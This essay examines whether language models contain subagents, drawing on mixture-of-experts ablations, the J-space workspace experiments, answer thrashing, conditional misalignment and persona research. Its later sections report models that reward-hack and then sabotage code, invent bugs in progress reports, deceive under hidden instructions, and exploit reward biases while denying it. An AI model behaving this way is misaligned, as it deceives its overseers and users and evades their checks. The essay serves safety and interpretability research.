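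Removing one expert usually has little effect. Athmaram and colleagues removed one expert that the router had chosen in passages about religion. The probability of religious words fell by 0.26 percentage points more than when they removed a comparison expert, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Removing a standing committee does far more damage. DeepSeek-V2-Lite answered 39% of exam questions correctly with no experts switched off. When Wang, Xu and colleagues switched off the committee in a single layer, the figure fell to 12% for an early layer, 9% for a middle one and 3% for a late one. In more than a third of cases, the model gave no answer. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare this with switching off random or equally busy experts, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage is specific to the committee.

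Athmaram and colleagues also did the reverse and forced Qwen3-30B-A3B to use experts that usually process a certain kind of token, by adding a fixed bonus to the router's scores for those experts. In Python code, a colon can come before a variable's type, and in a clock time it separates hours and minutes. When they sent the Python colon through the clock-time experts, the model wrote strings of digits instead of types. Digits rose from 9% to 79% of its output, compared with 2% when they sent the colon through random experts.

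Forcing a topic had much less effect on the text. Experts identified from Chinese religious words made English religious words seven times as likely as random experts did, but the probability was still below 1% and the text changed little. Experts for money had a similar effect on the probabilities and also didn't change the text. Experts for medicine, food and travel didn't reliably change even the probabilities. Athmaram and colleagues think digits persist because each one makes another more likely. When they forced the digit experts for only the first four tokens, 60% of the output was still digits.

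### Knowledge, goals and persistence

The loss of certain facts when 20 experts are removed is good evidence that a model's knowledge is partly localised, but it doesn't show that the experts have separate access to that knowledge. Every later layer can read what an expert adds to the residual stream, whatever the topic, as with a removable medical module. The same is true of experts trained on different owners' private data when they run together.

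The router can keep a fact out of use by not selecting the expert that supplies it. This may be part of why a model can recall something in English but not in Romanian. But the whole model then lacks the fact for that question. No part uses the fact while another part lacks it, so the model fails the test for separate knowledge.

None of these experiments applies the goal test, which would change what an output leads to and check whether one expert responds differently from the others. The forced colon gives some reason to expect that an expert wouldn't pass. The clock-time experts pushed the model towards digits where digits served no purpose, which looks like a habit triggered by the input rather than a choice of output for its effect. One of the digit strings was 188108824081, which is neither a Python type nor a time of day.

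An expert also has little opportunity to plan, because it runs once on one vector, adds its result and may not run on the next token. The router sets the weights before any expert has produced an output, so it doesn't choose between competing proposals. Two experts can raise the probability of different next words, but so can two attention heads in an ordinary transformer. On present evidence, experts are modules, not subagents. A larger circuit spanning many experts could conceivably pursue a goal, but this is also true of a circuit in a model without a router.

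The standing committee comes closest to passing the persistence test, since the same experts stay active across subjects. These experts keep the same job, such as handling "the" and "suppose", but nothing suggests that they work towards the same outcome in every task. The evidence for persistence is weaker for the specialists. Lasy and colleagues found that one expert does unrelated work in different contexts, and the experts associated with money never turned the text towards money, even though Athmaram and colleagues promoted them at every step. Removing the committee leaves a model that often can't answer, which is what we would expect from general damage and doesn't reveal a remaining part with aims of its own. Experts therefore have some persistent functions, but there is no evidence that they have persistent goals.

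### Fast and slow models, robots and memory modules

Some AI services use a router to choose between whole models. It sends easy questions to a fast, cheap model and hard ones to a slower model that reasons for longer. Suppose a correct answer earns 50 points, using the fast model deducts 1 point, and using the slow one deducts 10. If the fast model has an 80% chance of correctly answering a question about a hotel's check-in time and the slow one has a 95% chance, their expected values are 39 and 37.5, so the router should choose the fast model. If their chances on a question about altitude and heart disease are 40% and 90%, the expected values are 19 and 35, so it should choose the slow one.

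The two models usually differ in lasting knowledge because they have different weights, though they may both read the same conversation. They don't need different objectives. In this example, both try to answer correctly, and the router weighs correctness against cost. Only one model runs for each answer, so they don't produce it together. If a developer scored the slow model for thoroughness and the fast one for brevity, their goals could differ, but the presence of a router wouldn't be evidence that they did. To find out, the engineer would have to give both models the same question and change what a longer answer achieves.

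Robots whose planner and controller run at different speeds are a better example of separate information. The planner might process the camera image and the instruction five times a second, while the controller takes readings from the robot's joints and moves its motors 200 times a second. If the cup begins to slip while the robot is carrying tea to the grandfather, the controller can detect the slip and tighten the grip before the planner receives any new information. The planner may also have information the controller never needs, such as who the tea is for.

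Whether the planner and controller have separate objectives depends on how the developer trains them. If the developer trains both together to copy human demonstrations, they share one loss, even though they work at different speeds and read different inputs. If the developer rewards the planner for delivering tea quickly and the controller for keeping the robot upright, their objectives can conflict on a wet floor. The controller might then slow down against the planner's command. To find out whether the controller is a subagent or a reflex, the developer could change the consequences of a fall, for example with a safety harness, and see whether the controller learns to take more risks.

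A memory module may be a database that a language model searches or a trained table inside the network. A database can hold information that the model's weights don't contain, but that information stays separate only if access rules let one part of the system search the database and block another. A trained table is more like an expert, because it writes to the residual stream and learns from the same loss as the rest of the network. Storing information doesn't give either kind of memory an objective. A component that selects what to store might have one if the developer trained it on a separate score.

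### What the division of labour shows

The designs do show that giving different work to different parts can be useful. GLM-4.5-Air has 106 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion for each token. Specialisation also makes it possible to remove some parts with a modest loss of performance. Zhou and colleagues kept the three-quarters of expert neurons that mattered most across their nine kinds of text, and six models retained 91% to 98% of their average performance. *Unveiling Hidden Collaboration within Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) removed half of a model's experts, choosing them with one subject in mind at a time, and the loss of accuracy varied with both that subject and the subject of the test.

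Training can produce this division without anyone assigning the roles. Zhou and colleagues tracked it through the training of three families of open models. While the models were learning to predict text, the ranking of neurons by importance kept changing, with a correlation of 0.84 to 0.94 between successive saved versions. In later training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give better answers, the correlation was above 0.99. The neurons had largely settled into their roles before the training that does most to shape how a chatbot behaves towards users.

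## What can a language model know without being able to report it?

A model that names *Homo habilis* when asked a question in English, but fails when asked in another language, can use the fact for one task but not the other. Similarly, a bank manager might open a safe every morning by turning the dials but be unable to write down the combination at a desk. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) argue that to explain what someone does, we must specify both what information they have and under what conditions they can access it. An access table does this by listing the information available for each task.

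*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), by the same two philosophers, gives the idea a mathematical form. It represents a single state of mind as a set of credence functions, which assign probabilities to claims. Each function applies in a particular choice situation. The manager might give the right combination a probability of 0.99 at the dial, but at the desk give it the same tiny probability as every other combination. The manager is still one agent, acting on whichever probabilities apply at the time.

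*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* contrasts this divided state with an alternative based on how a thinker processes representations. The manager's behaviour fits either account. With a language model, researchers can inspect the network to see what form a piece of information takes and which tasks use that form.

### A fact that works in one direction

Suppose developers train a model on the sentence "The surgeon at the valley clinic is Ana Ruiz", and nothing else in its training data mentions her. The model's access table for this fact might look like this:

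| Task | Can the model use the fact? |
|---|---|
| Name the surgeon at the valley clinic | Yes |
| Give Ana Ruiz's job | Often not |
| Do either with the sentence in the context window | Yes |

The second row is the reversal curse, which researchers reported in 2023. Models that had learned facts in one order often couldn't answer questions that needed the other order. The training objective helps explain why. When a training sentence gives a description and then a name, training raises the probability of the name given the description, but the loss for that sentence has no term for the probability of the description given the name.

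The failure rates measured in 2023 don't apply to current models. Larger training sets contain more facts stated in both orders, and a model that writes out its reasoning may reach the answer indirectly. But language models generally still learn by predicting later tokens from earlier ones, so the problem is still most likely to occur with rare facts that appear in only one order.

### Adding one way and explaining another

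A model can also use a method that it doesn't describe when asked how it got an answer. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache recall a finding published by Anthropic researchers in 2025 that a language model's account of how it did an addition has little to do with how it reached the result.

A language model could add two numbers by one method and describe another. To add 36 and 59, it could combine a rough total, somewhere from 88 to 97, with a last digit of 5. Only 95 fits both. Its explanation could still describe adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1, because the texts it learned from explain addition that way. The sum would be right and the explanation would describe a valid method, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that the model had used a different one.

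The false account isn't evidence of lying, because lying requires access to the truth. Dehaene and Naccache compare it to the explanations people often make up for their own mental processes.

### Reading what a model could say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) searched Anthropic's Claude models for information that a model could put into words, whether or not it does. Most of their results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they checked the main ones on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

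Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects what the model outputs later. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. It gives the amount by which each number at the end of the network moves when one number at an earlier layer moves slightly. The researchers computed it on a thousand texts of 128 tokens each and took the average:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

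Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ at position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the stream at the end of the network, at the same position or a later one. To read an intermediate state, the lens multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then turns the result into words as the model does after its last layer:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The function "norm" rescales the vector, and $W_U$ is the matrix that scores the tokens. The result is a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model output.

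Averaging a nudge's effect across texts separates a general tendency to say a word from an effect specific to one text. If a nudge raises the later score for "Spanish" by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3 in three texts, its average effect is 0.3. If another nudge raises the score by 0.9 in one text but lowers it by 0.4 and 0.5 in the other two, its average effect is zero, and the lens does not detect it.

Each token in the vocabulary gets its own direction in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the states formed by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The directions run through the same numbers that carry everything else, so the J-space isn't a separate compartment. It never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. It held meaningful content from a little over a third of the way up the network until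 shortly before the end.

The researchers could also edit the model's internal state. They told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction and left the rest of the state alone, the model answered "Rugby".

To test whether the rest of the state could have the same effect, the researchers split the model's representation of a concept into a J-space component, which carried only 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space component put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder with a change of equal size.

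The J-space is linked to the model's words partly by design, since the lens selects directions for their effect on words. The J-space's role in silent reasoning is more surprising. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

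### One passage, four tasks

The clearest evidence that access depends on the task comes from an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues. They gave Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task on each of eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. While the model read the question, they replaced the passage's language in the J-space with another. The results below are for a Spanish passage, with "French" swapped in.

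| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence inserted into it | Detected | Detected |

Across the eight passages, answers of the first two kinds changed to match the swap in essentially every trial, while answers on the other two tasks stayed nearly the same. After the swap, the model's access table has incompatible entries, with the passage listed as French for naming its language and as Spanish for continuing it.

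One weakness is that the swap covered only the question. The passage kept its original representations, so the model might have continued in Spanish by attending to "Spanish" in the J-space there.

A second experiment addresses this gap by making the swap at every position. It used eleven passages broken into lines of a fixed width. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage, it broke lines at about the right column, yet the lens showed almost no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the J-space, and in one case the model correctly answered 46. They then replaced every count in the forties with the matching count in the sixties. The model now gave the length as 65, and when asked for the first letter of the count, it answered S instead of F, but its line breaks did not move.

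The model can report the length of a line, but it doesn't base that report on the representation it uses to break lines. Asking for the length brings the count into the J-space, where other operations can work on it.

Grammar works in a similar way. Gurnee and colleagues built a detector for past tense from the model's activity outside the J-space. Past-tense sentences moved the detector's reading by about six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's list. Telling the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past raised "past" in the J-space but barely changed the detector's reading.

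The lens can miss concepts, because it detects only those named by a single token. For example, it detected "blackmail" only as "black". Swapping one country for another changed the model's answers about capitals, languages and similar facts in 42 of 48 trials, but the same method never worked on simple relations between numbers. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens has the wrong directions for them. This doubt matters less for the line-width result, because that swap did change the length the model stated.

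### What survives without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space as a whole. At each position, over a range of layers, they removed the ten most active J-space directions, except those for words the model was already likely to output next. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

Across a set of fourteen tasks, Sonnet 4.5 remained almost as good at answering multiple-choice exam questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, finding answers in a passage, recognising ungrammatical sentences and picking the odd one out. It did much worse at translation, summaries, analogies, trivia, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets, falling well below an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee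 and colleagues think the written steps replace what the J-space would otherwise have to hold.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the loss as a loss of "higher-order cognitive functions" and lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. The trivia result doesn't fit that description well. Most of the tasks on which performance held up let the model choose or copy an answer, while most of those on which it dropped required the model to produce one, so the form of the answer may matter as much as the difficulty of the thinking.

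Gurnee and colleagues admit that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest that automatic tasks could be defined as those that don't need it. That would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true by definition, so testing it would require a separate measure of automaticity.

### Instructions not to think of something

A person who tries not to think of a white bear usually thinks of one. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying an unrelated sentence. It copied the sentence perfectly, but the forbidden concept appeared in its J-space in nearly every trial. In a related test, calling a concept irrelevant to the task kept it out of the J-space better than forbidding it.

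Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials across 40 concepts, and "damn" appeared in 82%. In the base model, the version before Anthropic trained it as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. None of these words appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. They could be a sign that the model monitors its own processing, but Gurnee and colleagues are cautious because the model might be responding to the instruction rather than to the failure.

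Another experiment compared naming a concept with avoiding it. For example, given a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, which implies France, the model had to name either that country or a different one. The researchers used 63 prompts that the model had handled correctly in both versions, and removed the direction for the implied concept from the early part of the J-space's range of layers. The model could still name the concept, but it failed to avoid it about five times as often. Removing the direction from later layers made the model less likely to say the word under either instruction. The model needs the direction for "France" early on to avoid saying the word, so access varies with depth as well as with the task.

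### Training answers to questions that nobody asks

If a model reasons silently with the same representations it would use to speak, training it to say something should also change what it does when it is silent. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

1. They took ten thousand tasks, let the model work on each, and cut the work off partway through.
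2. At the cut they added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. The model wrote a reflection with twenty principles in view from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out the values the company wants Claude to have.
4. They deleted the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection without them. Only the text of the reflection counted towards the loss.

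In the tests that followed, the researchers did not ask the model to reflect. In the first test, they put it in the middle of 27 long jobs in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one, then asked for a progress report. In the second, they gave it 100 professional roles with a hidden instruction to deceive, such as by overstating a client's legal risk. A language model graded five answers per case for dishonesty on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then repeated both tests after removing the J-space directions for ethical and reflective words that had become more active with training.

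| Test | Before training | After training | Before training, words removed | After training, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the invented bugs, removing the words shrank the difference between the untrained and trained models from 0.18 to 0.03, so those words account for most of the improvement. The second test gives much weaker support, because removing the words made the untrained model more dishonest too, and the difference shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of the training's effect on that test must come from something else, possibly J-space words that the researchers' list left out.

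### How close is this to the brain's workspace?

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s. According to the theory, the brain consists of many specialised processors that work in parallel and largely in isolation, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of the theory, see several parallels in Claude. The J-space holds what the model can report and has limited capacity. Many parts of the network read from it and write to it, and one representation in it can serve many tasks. Routine processing happens outside it. Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark in consciousness research, but they also list differences.

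| Feature | The brain, on this theory | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Ignition, or all-or-none entry | A stimulus near the threshold either takes hold or fades | Partial evidence |
| Capacity | About three or four items in working memory | About 25 active directions, but far fewer separate ideas |
| Recurrence | Loops between brain areas sustain a thought | No loops while the model computes one token |
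| Dedicated units | Neurons with long-range connections | None; the J-space shares its units with everything else |

Dehaene and Naccache's first draft treated ignition as missing, and Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment. They blended the input representations of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", using sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the layers, the model's state was close to that for one country or the other, even when the blend was nearly equal. Dehaene and Naccache still say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

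Competition for space between concepts was also modest. When Claude had to do mental arithmetic while copying a sentence, the answer reached the top of the lens's list in 95% of trials. That fell to 72% when Claude also had to hold another concept in mind.

The capacity figures depend on what one counts. Several directions can belong to one idea. For example, "whale", "fish" and "ocean" do when the model has read only "shark". When the model read lists of unrelated words, about six words stayed in the J-space across all layers, but only one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the contents are best understood as a single state of mind rather than dozens of separate items.

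They note that a model's sequence of layers can partly substitute for a recurrent loop, and that each new token lets the model build on its earlier output. Neither gives the model the spontaneous activity of a resting brain.

Their commentary came out of several rounds of discussion with the Anthropic team while the paper was still changing. It is an expert assessment, not an independent test. Anthropic has released code for the lens, and the website Neuronpedia offers it for models with public weights, so other researchers can try to reproduce the pattern in those models. They can't repeat the experiments on Claude without access to its weights.

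The theory's workspace is supposed to connect isolated, specialised processors. Claude seems to have something like the workspace without those processors, and this is the most important difference for the question of partition. Gurnee and colleagues say that a transformer has no obviously separable input processors, and that they haven't shown that the activity outside the J-space consists of encapsulated modules.

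### One knower with uneven access

A model would contain two knowers only if one part lacked information that another part could use. In the Spanish experiment, all four tasks draw on the fact that the passage is Spanish unless the experimenters intervene. Their swap can make it look as if there are two knowers, because it leaves one process with "Spanish" and another with "French". The length of a line is missing from the J-space only until a question requires it, and the same layers process the information in both forms. There is no barrier like the one developers create when they train medical facts into a removable block and then switch it off.

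The addition finding is harder to dismiss, because the model's explanation omits the method it actually used, even when someone asks for it. People likewise can't report the steps by which their brains work out a sentence's meaning. If researchers found an addition circuit with a definite boundary and showed that no later component could recover its method, they would have good evidence of a module with restricted access, though such a module wouldn't need to have a goal.

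The tasks also don't have conflicting goals. A model that answers "French" and keeps writing Spanish has wrong information for one of its tasks, and undoing the swap makes the results agree again. Each prompt sets only one task, so the two results don't compete for control of the same action. These experiments don't address whether a model that computes one answer and writes another is pursuing two goals.

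Dehaene and Naccache ask whether a suitably partitioned model could have two J-spaces that occasionally conflict, like the hemispheres of a split-brain patient. One might then hold "Spanish" and the other "French" without any intervention by an experimenter, and correcting the first would not change the second.

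## Do single language models show conflict between goals?

Single language models show internal conflict, but none of the conflict found so far requires subagents with separate goals to explain it. Suppose the household assistant is one model. It has competing response tendencies if two things it has learned push it towards different words, as when it keeps typing "March" after the family has moved the trip to April. It has context-dependent values if it puts the grandfather's health first in conversation but ignores his health when filling in booking forms. It contains subagents if one part of the network works to get the family to the mountains, another works to keep them at home, and each would act differently if its outputs had different effects. Competing tendencies alone can make a model look as if it contains two agents with conflicting goals.

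### Working out 24 and writing 48

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Opus 4.6 describes cases from training in which the model worked out one answer and kept writing another. Anthropic calls this answer thrashing. In the published example, the model had to find the area $S$ of a triangle and reached

$$-\tfrac12 S=-12$$

which gives $S=24$. It wrote 48, noticed the mistake, complained that it kept writing 48 by accident, and wrote 48 again. It suggested that a demon had possessed it. At the end it redid the last step correctly, got 24, and put 48 in the box for the final answer.

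Anthropic often saw this on problems whose training label was wrong. Here the label was 48, so training had given the model a higher reward for the wrong answer. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to a rewarded output, which here was apparently memory rather than calculation. Anthropic's researchers traced the "48" with an attribution graph, a map of which internal features contributed to an output. They found a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem, before it had calculated anything. They also used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. For a token in the problem, it produced the description "the standard answer is 48".

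This could produce the back-and-forth even if neither the memory nor the calculation has a goal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the memory adds 4 to the score for "48", the calculation adds 3 to the score for "24", and every other number has a negligible probability. Softmax then gives "48" a probability of 73%. If the model has just written that it must stop typing 48, the score for "24" may rise to 5. The probability of "48" then falls to 27%, which is still high enough for it to come up again within a few attempts.

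A subagent with the goal of making 48 the final answer could also have used a better method, which was to change the working so that it gave 48 and avoid any conflict with the rest of the model. In the transcript, the working gave 24 even in the last lines. This is only one transcript, but it fits a memorised response better than a goal.

The later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, supports the same reading. Anthropic found thrashing there too, but no longer blames it only on wrong labels, because it also occurred with things like variable names in code. Anthropic now suggests that memorised sequences in general can cause it. *Answer Thrashing*, a page of notes on the card, transcribes an example in which the model tries to type "UseDefaultIfEmpty" but keeps producing "UseFieldNameByDefault", an error that serves no obvious goal.

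Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of training transcripts, and about 70% less often in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6. The model usually recovers, though it sometimes gives up and returns something like an empty list. According to the Opus 4.6 card, a feature for panic and anxiety was active in 0.5% of training episodes, but many of those episodes involved no thrashing.

The emotion-related features are the most striking part of the evidence, but they do little to show that there were two goals. In Mythos Preview, representations of "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rise, on average across 40 cases, when the model first gives the wrong answer, and fall back when it recovers. That timing looks more like a response to the error than its cause. In Opus 4.6, a frustration feature was also active when the model got stuck on a difficult integral and every approach led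 back to $I=I$, even though nothing was pulling it towards a second answer.

### Thirty changes of answer

A model can also go back and forth because it can't decide which answer is right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a probability problem on which the model switched 30 times between two defensible answers, 1/3 and 2/5. It reasoned that 2/5 used more of the problem's setup, while 1/3 made the problem better posed. The two answers come from different readings of the question, so a clearer question would end the disagreement. In the triangle case, by contrast, the model had no argument for 48.

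Transcripts with ten or more such reversals never exceeded 4% of those sampled during Opus 5's later training. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the figure passed 10% early on. So prolonged indecision is much more common than thrashing, and counting both as conflicts between goals would give a very misleading total.

Anthropic also scores its models for "internal conflict". One language model questions another in a few thousand simulated investigations and looks for signs of tension between incompatible beliefs, drives or values. Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5, and Opus 5 scored lower than Opus 4.8. The score is useful for comparing models, but it groups beliefs with drives and values, so it can't distinguish a factual disagreement from a goal conflict.

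A model's statements about its own conflicts are even weaker evidence. In the same kind of test, Opus 4.6 described its own "deep, trained pull toward accommodation" and sometimes objected to rules on the grounds that they protected Anthropic more than the user. It could have made such remarks because it has two sets of values, or because it learned from the many texts in which people complain about their employers. When researchers asked Opus 5 about the document that describes its intended values, it often added that it couldn't fully tell whether it disagreed or had just learned to express disagreement.

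### Good in chat, bad elsewhere

Some models behave well or badly depending on the task. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, November 2025) trained a model on programming tasks in which it could get the reward by cheating. It learned to cheat and also started to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging code. Further training on ordinary chat made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools over many steps.

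*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model comes to behave this way. It builds on an earlier discovery, emergent misalignment. A model trained to write insecure code without disclosing that it is insecure may go on to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice, although its new training data contained only code. Mixing harmless examples into that data seems to prevent this, since the model then answers standard test questions normally. Dubiński and colleagues asked the same questions with small cues from the bad training data added.

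In one experiment, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes, a fifth of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient, and the other recipes were safe. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip. The table compares this with some of the researchers' other results.

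| Model and training | Cue | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | Fishing trip instead of road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, the rest good chat | Answer formatted as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code, the rest good chat | The same | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | The same | Close to 0% | 0.41% |
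| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | A note about preparing a class | Close to 0% | 7.1% |

Except in the first row, the figures are averages over eight questions. A control model trained on secure code showed almost no misalignment when given the note about a class, so the note alone doesn't cause it. The experiments are small and artificial, and the models are no longer current, but real training data also mixes a few bad examples with many good ones.

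If some part of these models were pursuing a harmful goal, we would expect its behavior to depend on what an instruction means. Another experiment suggests that wording matters more. The training data included 90 answers, all in an unusual format, that matched Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him. Models trained on it gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers when the test question used that format. Dubiński and colleagues then trained new models with an added instruction, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", to account for the strange answers. In nine of ten training runs, this largely stopped the models from naming Hitler when the test included no such instruction. When the test did include the instruction, nearly every answer named Hitler. Many of these models also named Hitler in a substantial share of answers when given the opposite instruction, never to adopt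 unexpected characters.

On average, models trained on a higher share of insecure code gave more misaligned answers when the cue was present. But on some questions, such as what the model would ask for if it had one wish, the rate of misaligned answers rose and then fell as the share of insecure code increased. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of several mixes to check this, and the difference was too large to be noise.

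They conclude that models learn "conditional personas", and that an insignificant cue can give a model a completely different persona. The cue brings out a wider range of bad behaviour than the poison or insecure code in the training data, which supports their conclusion. This is good evidence for context-dependent values in a loose sense, but the bad answers needn't serve a common end. An unpleasant character might both make a sexist remark and give dangerous advice, though neither helps bring about the other. The test for a goal would be to keep the cue in place and change what the bad answers achieve.

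The good and bad behaviours also don't usually occur together. Without the cue, the bad behaviour is almost absent, so it can't compete with the good behaviour. A single rule, "behave badly around fish", would produce the same results.

### Characters that take turns

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model acquires such characters by learning to simulate the many kinds of people and fictional characters in the text it is trained to predict. Later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character the user talks to. In their view, the model itself is more like an author or an actor than like any of the characters.

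*R$^2$A* (2026), a paper on controlling personas, turns this account into a formula. For a finite list of characters $z$, the probability that the model writes the text $\tau$ in the context $x$ is

$$\pi(\tau\mid x)=\sum_z q(z\mid x)\,P(\tau\mid x,z)$$

Here $q(z\mid x)$ is the probability that the model selects character $z$ in context $x$, and $P(\tau\mid x,z)$ is the probability that this character writes text $\tau$ in that context.

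Suppose a model can play only two characters, a careful one that gives a misaligned answer 0.1% of the time and a reckless one that does so half the time. If the model selects the reckless character once in a thousand times, 0.15% of its answers are misaligned. If a cue raises the reckless character's share to 45%, the figure becomes 22.6%. GPT-4o showed a jump of about this size when Dubiński and colleagues asked for a Python string. However, a single character that misbehaves 22.6% of the time when it sees the cue would give the same result. *R$^2$A* notes that the formula describes the model's behavior and does not require separate modules for choosing a character and playing it.

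The formula is also a linear pool, which means that one character at a time determines the output, without bargaining or voting among them. In the logarithmic pool used to explain the Waluigi effect, every character would affect every word. Output rates alone can't show which pool is closer to the mechanism inside a model.

Evidence so far about the mechanism suggests that a model's characters share one system. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) had models play many characters and recorded the average internal state for each. These states form a "persona space" whose main direction of variation runs roughly from the other characters to the Assistant. This held for several models, including Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In this picture, each character is a position in a single space with no boundaries between regions, like a colour on a colour wheel.

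The Assistant character does seem to be special. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that models with assistant training can recognise when they are producing text themselves, while models without it can't. The paper interprets this as recognition of the Assistant character. On this view, if a model has anything like a self, it is the character that assistant training shaped.

Whether a change of behaviour counts as a change of character depends on the definition. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona by traits, values and style that persist across everything a speaker writes. Behaviour may vary with the situation, as when someone writes formally at work and casually to friends, but the values must be consistent. By this standard, the model trained on fish recipes has two personas, or one incomplete one. According to the paper, developers may build the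 Assistant from fragments of many speakers and give it values they never intended. Such an Assistant could easily have inconsistent values without containing a persona that holds them.

All of this concerns the characters, but Marks and colleagues leave open whether, as developers use more reinforcement learning, models will develop agency that belongs to no persona. Such agency, if it had its own goal and steered whichever character was speaking, would be a much better candidate for a subagent than the characters are. To detect it, researchers would have to find quite different characters pursuing the same goal, including characters with no reason to pursue it.

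### A second persona that reports on the first

If two personas had separate knowledge, one couldn't reveal what the other had learned. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, trained a second persona to do exactly that. They used an adapter, a small addition to the model's weights that a program can switch on and off. For each weight matrix $W$ that it changes, the adapter adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

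$$W'=W+BA$$

The model first answers the user with the adapter off. The program then inserts a special marker and a sentence that invites an honest review, and switches the adapter on. The second persona writes a review ending in "pass" or "fail", and the program deletes the review before the conversation continues. The main persona therefore never sees the review, and the second persona can't affect the answer it reviews.

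Dietz and colleagues tested this on a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had deliberately trained to have a hidden flaw. Its training included invented facts about which answers the scoring system rated highly, such as those with countries' populations in parentheses. The model learned to exploit these supposed biases and to deny doing so. Because the biases are fictional, an outsider can't know which details of an answer come from them.

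| Reviewer | Flawed answers flagged | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The flawed model, adapter off | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Second persona, adapter on for the whole conversation | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Second persona, adapter on for the review only | 78.0% | 91.5% |

For both versions in the table, Dietz and colleagues trained the adapter on answers from an ordinary Llama, which had never learned the invented preferences. The second persona's knowledge of them must therefore have come from the weights it shares with the first. The second persona often described the preferences in its reviews, and sometimes cited a fictional Oxford study about them by name. When the researchers switched the adapter on in an empty conversation and asked about hidden biases, it listed several, such as asking for tips in German and avoiding formal language in Japanese.

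The headline comparison, 96% against a baseline of almost nothing, makes the effect look larger than it is. The 96% is the average of the last two columns, and the flawed model scores 50% by that measure because it approves every answer. An ordinary Llama catches almost half the flawed answers just by reading them. A fairer test of hidden knowledge would give an ordinary Llama the same reviewer training and count how many flawed answers it catches.

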